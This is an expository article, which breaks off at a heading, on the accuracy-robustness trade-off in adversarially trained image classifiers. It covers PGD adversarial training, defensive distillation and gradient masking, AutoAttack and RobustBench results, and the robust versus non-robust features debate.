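# The accuracy-robustness trade-off in adversarially trained image classifiers, and distillation from clean and robust teachers

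## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and distillation

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as car, cat or the digit 7. A network that classifies ordinary pictures well can still fail on an adversarial example, a picture to which someone has added a disturbance too faint for a person to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, includes such pictures in the training. It partly works, but the resulting network usually recognises ordinary pictures less well than an undefended one. This loss is called the accuracy-robustness trade-off. Several proposed remedies draw on knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an already trained network (the teacher). Some use two teachers, one good at ordinary pictures and one good at disturbed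 ones.

### What a classifier computes

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

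$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and car, produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for a picture. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about (0.94, 0.05, 0.02), so the classifier predicts cat.

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. For a single correct class, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that class. The loss is 0.07 if the picture shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog. Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can also use gradients, holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels to raise the loss.

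### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example in relation to an image that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is any other valid image that lies within a distance ε of that image and that the network assigns to a different class. The distance measure and ε together form the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do.

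Most work on this trade-off uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe it as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels change. All 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image may therefore change at once. The usual limit is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, because colour values can't be negative.

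This limit is only a convenient stand-in for "looks the same to a person". A picture rotated by a few degrees also looks the same but lies far outside the limit. Robustness in this literature therefore means resistance to one precisely defined kind of change. Researchers assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the network and its weights, which they call the white-box setting. Carlini and Wagner consider this assumption realistic as well as cautious, since an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute and transfer attacks from it.

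### Adversarial training, one step at a time

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its now standard form. They wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct class, δ for the disturbance and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted disturbance that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no permitted attack could succeed.

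Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) uses a typical recipe of ten steps of size 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, after a random start of size 0.001. The procedure for one batch of images is as follows:

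1. Add a tiny random offset to every pixel value. An offset of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so a value of 120 might start at 120.2.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Only its sign matters: move each value up by 2 levels if that raises the loss, down by 2 if the reverse does.
3. Project, which means putting back any value that has left the permitted range. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the example pixel goes to 122.2, 124.2 and 126.2. The fourth step would take it to 128.2, and the projection returns it to 128.
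4. Repeat until ten steps are done. Ten steps of 2 could cover 20 levels, so many values reach the edge early and spend the remaining steps there, or turn back if the sign changes.
5. Feed the finished images to the network with their correct labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.

The attack on the next batch is then computed against the updated weights, whereas adding a fixed set of perturbed images to the data would leave the attacks unchanged throughout training. Because adversarial training recomputes the attack for every batch, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

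It is not obvious that step 5 reduces the worst-case loss, since the worst disturbance changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem covers the case where the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, but neural networks satisfy neither condition, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. PGD runs from many random starting points also reached different disturbances with very similar losses, which suggests that a single run usually finds a disturbance close to the worst that gradient methods can find. They trained with seven steps rather than ten, and later papers vary the details further.

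### Robust accuracy is a statement about an attack

Two numbers describe a finished network. Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack, and the figure means little unless the attack and the limit come with it. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with a limit of 8/255:

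| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an undefended copy of the network | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM (a single full-sized gradient step) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The weights are the same in every row. This network would have seemed almost invulnerable if tested only on images crafted against an undefended copy.

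An image is robust if no permitted disturbance changes the classifier's answer. Even if one counts only whole brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values has up to seventeen permitted settings, which gives far too many combinations to check. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a disturbance that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Proving a lower bound is possible in principle, but Carlini and Wagner describe it as substantially harder in practice.

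A bound can also be loose because the defence spoils the gradient that the attacker follows without removing the adversarial examples. This is a worse problem than using too few attack steps. The best-known case involves distillation.

### Temperature, soft labels and the distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, aimed to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one. They observed that a trained network's output contains more information than its top prediction. In the toy example, the teacher assigns dog nearly three times the probability of car, which provides some information about what cats look like. An ordinary label, which puts probability 1 on cat and 0 elsewhere, lacks this information. The teacher's full distribution, when used as a training target, is called a soft label.

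The trouble is that a confident teacher makes the informative part tiny. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by dividing all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 is the ordinary softmax. Higher values flatten the distribution without changing the order of the classes. For the logits (4, 1, 0):

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Car | Entropy |
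|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.752 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.002 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1.083 |

The last column measures how spread out each distribution is by its entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, using natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when $C$ classes share the probability equally. For three classes the maximum is 1.099, and the toy teacher's entropy is close to that at a temperature of 10.

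Training the student also requires a measure of how far its distribution Q is from the teacher's distribution P. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If an untrained student gives each class a probability of one third, its divergence from the teacher at temperature 1 is 0.824, which is log 3 minus the teacher's entropy. The order of the arguments matters, since exchanging P and Q gives 1.301. Cross-entropy against a soft label equals the teacher's entropy plus the student's divergence from the teacher. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising either quantity trains the student in the same way.

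The ordinary distillation loss combines the teacher's soft labels with the true label:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, CE(y, Q_1) + \alpha\, T^2\, KL(P_T \,\|\, Q_T)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy with the true label y, the subscript is the softmax temperature, and α sets the balance between the true label and the teacher. Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with considerably less weight on the true label than on the teacher. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

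The factor T² keeps the true labels from dominating training as the temperature rises. The gradient of the soft-label term with respect to a student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, and the numerator also shrinks because a higher temperature flattens both distributions. For the untrained student above, the gradient on the cat logit has size 0.60 at temperature 1 and only 0.05 at temperature 4. Multiplying the second figure by T² = 16 brings it to 0.84, the same order of magnitude as at temperature 1.

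The method worked for its original purpose. On the test set of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20. All the images were clean, and the procedure did not address attacks.

### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using distillation for security. They trained a network at a high temperature, collected its soft labels, and trained a second network of the same size on those labels at the same temperature. They then set the temperature back to 1 for inference. They expected soft labels to make the second network smoother, so that small changes in the input would change its output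 only slightly. In their tests, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and the gradients that attackers rely on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed where the small gradients came from. A network that trains at temperature 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. To produce (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) during training, the toy network would need logits of (400, 100, 0). At temperature 1, those logits give cat a probability of 1 and dog a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss is then flat and its gradient vanishes. But the larger scale doesn't change the order of the logits, so the answer still changes from cat to dog at the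 same inputs.

The measurements agreed with this account. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in the undistilled network and 482 in the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network. In a longer paper that year, they built new attacks for three distance measures, including L-infinity, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on defensively distilled networks.

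Defensive distillation is now obsolete, and its failure is an example of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) repeats a definition under which a defence causes gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for finding adversarial examples. Adversarial distillation, a later family of methods that uses a teacher inside adversarial training, does not depend on gradient masking, because the student trains on attacked images. Gradient masking is still a reason to doubt any new defence whose only evidence is a failed gradient attack.

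### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make that suspicion cheap to check. They traced the failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and noted that most papers relied on PGD or something weaker. AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that the user does not touch:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
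- the same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at up to nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest disturbance that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and so cannot suffer from masked ones.

The replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio, solves the scaling problem because it stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number. A defender therefore gains nothing by inflating them. In its basic form, the loss is the negative of the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the first class is correct, the loss is −3/4 for logits of (4, 1, 0) and −300/400, which is also −3/4, for (400, 100, 0).

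AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Different attacks succeed on different images, so combining them can lower the measured accuracy further. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the strongest single attack left 31.19% accuracy and the four together left 29.35%, while the original paper had reported 58.6%. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The accuracy of the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues fell comparatively little, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

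AutoAttack's figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present the attack as the minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result because other attacks may do better (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). For comparing methods, though, an AutoAttack figure is much more reliable than one from a single PGD run.

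Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The architecture that reached 87.3% in the table above reaches 95.2% with ordinary training. One might expect clean accuracy to improve instead, because the undisturbed image is among the permitted ones, so a network that handles the worst case must handle that one too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view along these lines, in which the attacker supplies the most instructive extra training data possible. In practice, however, the worst-case loss never gets near zero on CIFAR-10. Can one network have both a standard model's clean accuracy and a robust model's resistance to attack?

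## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by the difference between a network's clean accuracy after ordinary training and its clean accuracy when trained adversarially instead. Published results on CIFAR-10 suggest a loss of anywhere from about one percentage point to more than twelve. Much of this variation reflects differences in the perturbation limit, network size and the number of training images, so a reported loss means little without these details.

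### The loss at different perturbation limits

Tsipras and colleagues ran this comparison in 2018 at several L-infinity limits. They also trained a third version of each network on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Robust accuracy in each row is accuracy under attacks at that row's limit.

| Dataset and limit | Clean: ordinary | Clean: adversarial | Clean: half-and-half | Robust: adversarial | Robust: half-and-half |
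|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 99.43% | 95.05% | 95.29% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 98.99% | 99.22% | 92.86% | 90.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 99.17% | 89.92% | 89.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

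On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255, so each doubling of the limit slightly more than doubled the loss. The ordinary network had 0.99% robust accuracy at 2/255 and none at 8/255. At 8/255, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 41.9 points while lowering clean accuracy by 12.6 points.

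Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much less on MNIST. The perturbation limits there are fractions of the full brightness range, so a limit of 0.3 allows a change of about 77 levels out of 255, yet even this limit lowered clean accuracy by only 1.9 points. At a limit of 0.1, the adversarially trained network was 0.05 points more accurate than the standard one, a difference of five images in a test set of 10,000.

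These numbers are now dated, and the CIFAR-10 network was narrow even for its time. Mądry and colleagues' wider network lost about 8 points of clean accuracy when trained against perturbations of up to 8/255.

The half-and-half networks provide a test of whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it includes no undisturbed images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding clean images raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4, so the average of the two rose only from 60.8% to 61.1%. At the two smaller limits, the average fell slightly. On CIFAR-10, then, mixing in clean images mostly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy. The trade was better on MNIST at 0.3, where clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4.

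ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. Tsipras and colleagues used only a subset, with the classes merged into a few broad groups such as dog, bird and insect, and their plots show clean accuracy declining there too as the limit rises. For the full dataset, the older reference points are three networks that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the software package that accompanies the leaderboard, list them at a limit of 4/255:

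| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.32% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The ResNet-50 lost 12.5 points. That is about what the narrow CIFAR-10 network lost, at half the perturbation limit.

### The best robust classifiers in 2026

RobustBench ranks its entries by the lowest robust accuracy found in any accepted evaluation, which is usually the AutoAttack figure. One CIFAR-10 entry reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because a modified attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

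The table below gives the leaders on 2 April 2026 for CIFAR-10, on 3 April for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small picture in 100 classes) and on 22 May for ImageNet. It also gives the highest-ranked CIFAR entries for which RobustBench lists no additional training images of any kind. A WideResNet's name gives its depth and width, which determine its number of weights. For example, a WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives 196.5 million weights for Swin-L, a large transformer network. RobustBench has no standard network for CIFAR-100, so that row uses a published accuracy collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

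| Dataset and limit | Network | Weights (millions) | Additional images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (leader) | 366 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | WideResNet-34-20 | 185 | none listed | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| | WideResNet-28-10, standard | 36.5 | none listed | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (leader) | 267 | 50 million synthetic | 75.22% | 42.67% |
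| | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | none listed | 65.93% | 32.52% |
| | WideResNet-28-10, standard | 36.5 | none listed | 80.75% | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (leader) | 197 | not recorded | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | ResNet-50, standard | 26 | not recorded | 76.52% | 0.00% |

RobustBench does not count synthetic images (those produced by a generative model) in its leaderboard's "extra data" column. The top CIFAR-10 model is therefore listed as using no extra data, although it trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 real images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

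Without additional images, results have changed less than the top of the leaderboard suggests. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The best entry without additional images is 14 points more robust but about one point worse on clean images. This is partly because the leaderboard ranks entries only by robust accuracy. Most users would probably prefer a smaller WideResNet-34-10 two places lower, which has 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy.

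A few entries combine the outputs of two networks to beat the standard CIFAR-10 network on clean images while staying robust. MixedNUTS pairs a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and a best known robust accuracy of 69.71%. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images (50 million) reaches 93.25% and 70.69%, respectively. MixedNUTS is about two points more accurate on clean images and one point less accurate under attack, but the user has to store and run both networks.

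The top two networks on the ImageNet leaderboard are too close to rank reliably. The second, also a Swin-L, trails the leader by 0.12 points, which is six images if the test uses 5,000, as in the evaluation command that Croce and colleagues give. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for the second network on a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 59.56% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard also omits a model that may be more robust than both. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) claims an AutoAttack accuracy 11.4 points above the best earlier result, for a very large vision transformer trained on the DataComp-1B dataset.

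### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

The table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy, because the leading robust models are also much larger than the standard networks they are compared with. On CIFAR-10, the robust leader is 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the standard network, but it has ten times as many weights, and only it was trained on the synthetic images. On ImageNet, the robust leader is 2.1 points more accurate on clean images, but it is a modern transformer with about eight times as many weights as the standard ResNet-50. An ordinary classifier would presumably also gain from a larger network and more images, so a fair test would give it both.

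The standard and adversarial training runs should use the same architecture, training images and training length. Comparisons with other papers also require matching perturbation limits. A drop in clean accuracy at 4/255 on ImageNet isn't directly comparable to one at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because both the limit and the dataset differ.

Even when the architectures match, the measured loss in clean accuracy depends on which standard network is used for comparison. The strongest robust WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 list has 92.16% clean accuracy, 2.6 points below RobustBench's standard network of the same design. Bunzel cites 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, from the paper that introduced the architecture, which would make the loss 3.8 points. The 1.2-point difference between these estimates is larger than the 1.1-point gap at the top of the leaderboard. The training data also differs,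 because the robust network had 20 million synthetic images.

Training length is the hardest condition to match. Each adversarial update includes an attack, so an adversarial run takes much more computation than a standard run with the same number of updates. Differences in training length also complicate comparisons among robust networks. Reznik and colleagues studied four ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-101 with 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy and a Swin-L with 79.7% and 62.3%. The Swin-L is over four times as large, but it also trained for longer, with 300 passes through the data, and used stronger image augmentation. These figures therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to architecture.

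Bunzel made the most systematic attempt to put a number on the cost, with 186 models from RobustBench. The mean gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points, depend heavily on the reference:

| Standard reference | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard classifier on record | 12.0 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Same or similar architecture | 7.6 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
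| Same architecture only | 7.9 | 14.0 | 8.5 |

The first row fails almost every condition. It sets robust networks of all sizes against the best standard classifiers anyone has published, some of which had enormous additional datasets. The second row is better, but about half of its matches are substitutes. A WideResNet-70-16, for example, borrows the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is lower than the figure for a WideResNet-28-10 and probably understates the loss. Even in the third row the standard accuracies come from other people's training runs, with other recipes and without the synthetic images that many robust entries used. (The study is a preprint, and some of its figure captions contradict its tables.)

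Any average over the leaderboard also mixes good defences with failed ones. One CIFAR-10 entry has 93.79% clean accuracy but only 0.26% robust accuracy, so it lowers the average clean loss while providing almost no defence. A five-layer network built for provable robustness has only 44.73% clean accuracy, which raises the average. The mean losses of roughly 8 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly twice that on CIFAR-100, are therefore reasonable only as rough estimates.

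Any figure for lost clean accuracy also has to come with the robust accuracy gained, since a single method can often produce several combinations of the two. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021) has three versions of a WideResNet-34-10 on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100. One has 60.64% clean and 29.33% robust accuracy, and another has 70.25% and 27.16%. The second ranks six places below the first despite its much higher clean accuracy.

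Tsipras and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture on the same dataset in different ways. The 12.6-point drop in clean accuracy they found at 8/255 therefore isolates the effect of adversarial training better than any leaderboard comparison, though it applies to a small network from 2018.

### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of each dataset and found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few labelled images. The effect was clear on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. The benefit shrank as they added images, and past a certain point the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

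Tsipras and colleagues explain this as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting accidents of its training set. A network can't learn from a few hundred digits which small differences to ignore, and adversarial training supplies some of that information. This helps only if a good classifier for the task should ignore those differences anyway, which seems truer of digits than of photographs. The experiment shows that adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't offer a way to avoid the loss when training on all of CIFAR-10. The comparison was with ordinary training, so other kinds of regularisation might have helped a small dataset as much. Tsipras and colleagues also prove, for an artificial dataset, that a trade-off can persist even with unlimited examples.

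AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2020, raised clean accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset by training on both clean and attacked images, with separate batch normalization layers for each. A batch normalization layer takes the signals inside the network, subtracts their average over the current batch and divides by their spread. Clean and attacked images produce signals with different averages and spreads, so a layer shared by both would use values that fit neither exactly. The two kinds of image share all the network's other weights. After training, the user discards the normalization layers for attacked images and classifies every image with the clean ones.

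AdvProp differs from the half-and-half training of Tsipras and colleagues, in which clean and attacked images shared every layer and, at 8/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 7.5 points below that of ordinary training. The datasets, networks and attacks also differ, so the normalization layers may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, AdvProp suggests that training on attacked images need not hurt clean accuracy. It does not produce a robust classifier with standard accuracy, because it is designed to improve ordinary classifiers and discards the layers adapted to attacked images after training.

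## Whether the data force a trade-off

Better training methods could one day remove the loss of clean accuracy, unless the images and their labels make it unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that it may be unavoidable. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier that aims only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps to predict the label, however faint.
2. An attacker can reverse some of these patterns without exceeding the perturbation limit.
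3. The patterns that the attacker can't reverse do not predict the label perfectly.
4. A classifier that relies on reversible patterns therefore fails under attack, and one that ignores them gets some clean images wrong.

The claim that no classifier can have both properties depends on step 3. Without that step, the argument explains only why ordinary training produces vulnerable networks.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

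Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset in which every step provably holds. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and $n$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{n+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label. If $n$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time.

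The average of all the weak features is far more reliable. Averaging leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01. The sign of the average is therefore correct with probability

$$\Pr\left[\mathcal{N}\left(\eta, \tfrac{1}{n}\right) > 0\right] = \Phi(\eta\sqrt{n}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Here $\eta\sqrt{n}$ is 3, which gives an accuracy of 99.87%. A classifier that ignores the strong feature altogether thus beats one that uses nothing else.

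Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a positive example moves its mean from +0.03 to −0.03, the mean for negative examples. The accuracy of averaging the weak features falls to $\Phi((\eta-\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}) = \Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. The strong feature remains useful, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

A classifier could combine the strong and weak features in some cleverer way, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that covers every classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-q$, then robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

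$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, q.$$

To see why, consider an attacked positive example. Its strong feature is usually +1, while its weak features look negative. Some clean examples have the same combination, namely negative ones whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so any rule that gets the attacked example right gets the clean one wrong. The combination occurs with probability $p$ among attacked positive examples and $1-p$ among clean negative ones. At $p$ = 0.95 the ratio is 19, so one percentage point of clean error buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

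| Clean accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and adversarial examples, as in the last row. More training data would not help, because the bound applies to the distribution itself. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is derived from the true distribution and makes the fewest possible errors on clean examples, is vulnerable here. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training on such data gives a linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it $p$ on both.

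To check whether real images resemble this dataset, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. An ordinary classifier trained on only the well-correlated pixels was also robust, and adding the other pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results qualitatively match the dataset, but the task is very simple. Tsipras and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out a classifier for photographs that is both accurate and robust. They add that even if one exists, present networks may get part of their accuracy from brittle features, and would lose that part under adversarial training.

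### Robust and non-robust features in real images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such brittle features in standard image datasets. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature $f$ is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted disturbance for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the artificial dataset above, an attack lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.84 for the strong feature and from 0.03 to −0.03 for a weak feature.

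Their central experiment trains a network on images whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose a target class, such as dog.
2. Compute a small disturbance that makes an ordinary network classify the cat as a dog.
3. Store the disturbed image with the label "dog". To a person, it is a mislabelled cat.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

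If the disturbances merely exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should learn nothing about real dogs. It learned a good deal:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Disturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Disturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The random-target result may be flawed because the disturbance could also add a little of the target's robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed-target result is harder to attribute to leakage. In that version, every cat might be labelled "dog", so a network that learned the visible shapes would call real cats dogs and fail the test. Despite these misleading shapes, the network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10,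 well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse and built a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the activations in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer matched those for the original. A network trained normally on these images had good clean accuracy and substantial robustness on the original test set. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

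Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a network can't learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It is also unclear what non-robust features consist of. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so can't be cleanly separated from robust features.

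The relabelling experiment is good evidence for the first two steps of the argument, that ordinary networks use patterns that predict the label and that a small disturbance can reverse these patterns. It doesn't test the third step, because it doesn't measure how much accuracy the robust features could provide by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues describe a closely related artificial dataset on which adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, finds a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still offers non-robust features as an explanation of the trade-off, but they explain it fully only if the robust features are insufficient by themselves.

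### Natural error, boundary error and the TRADES loss

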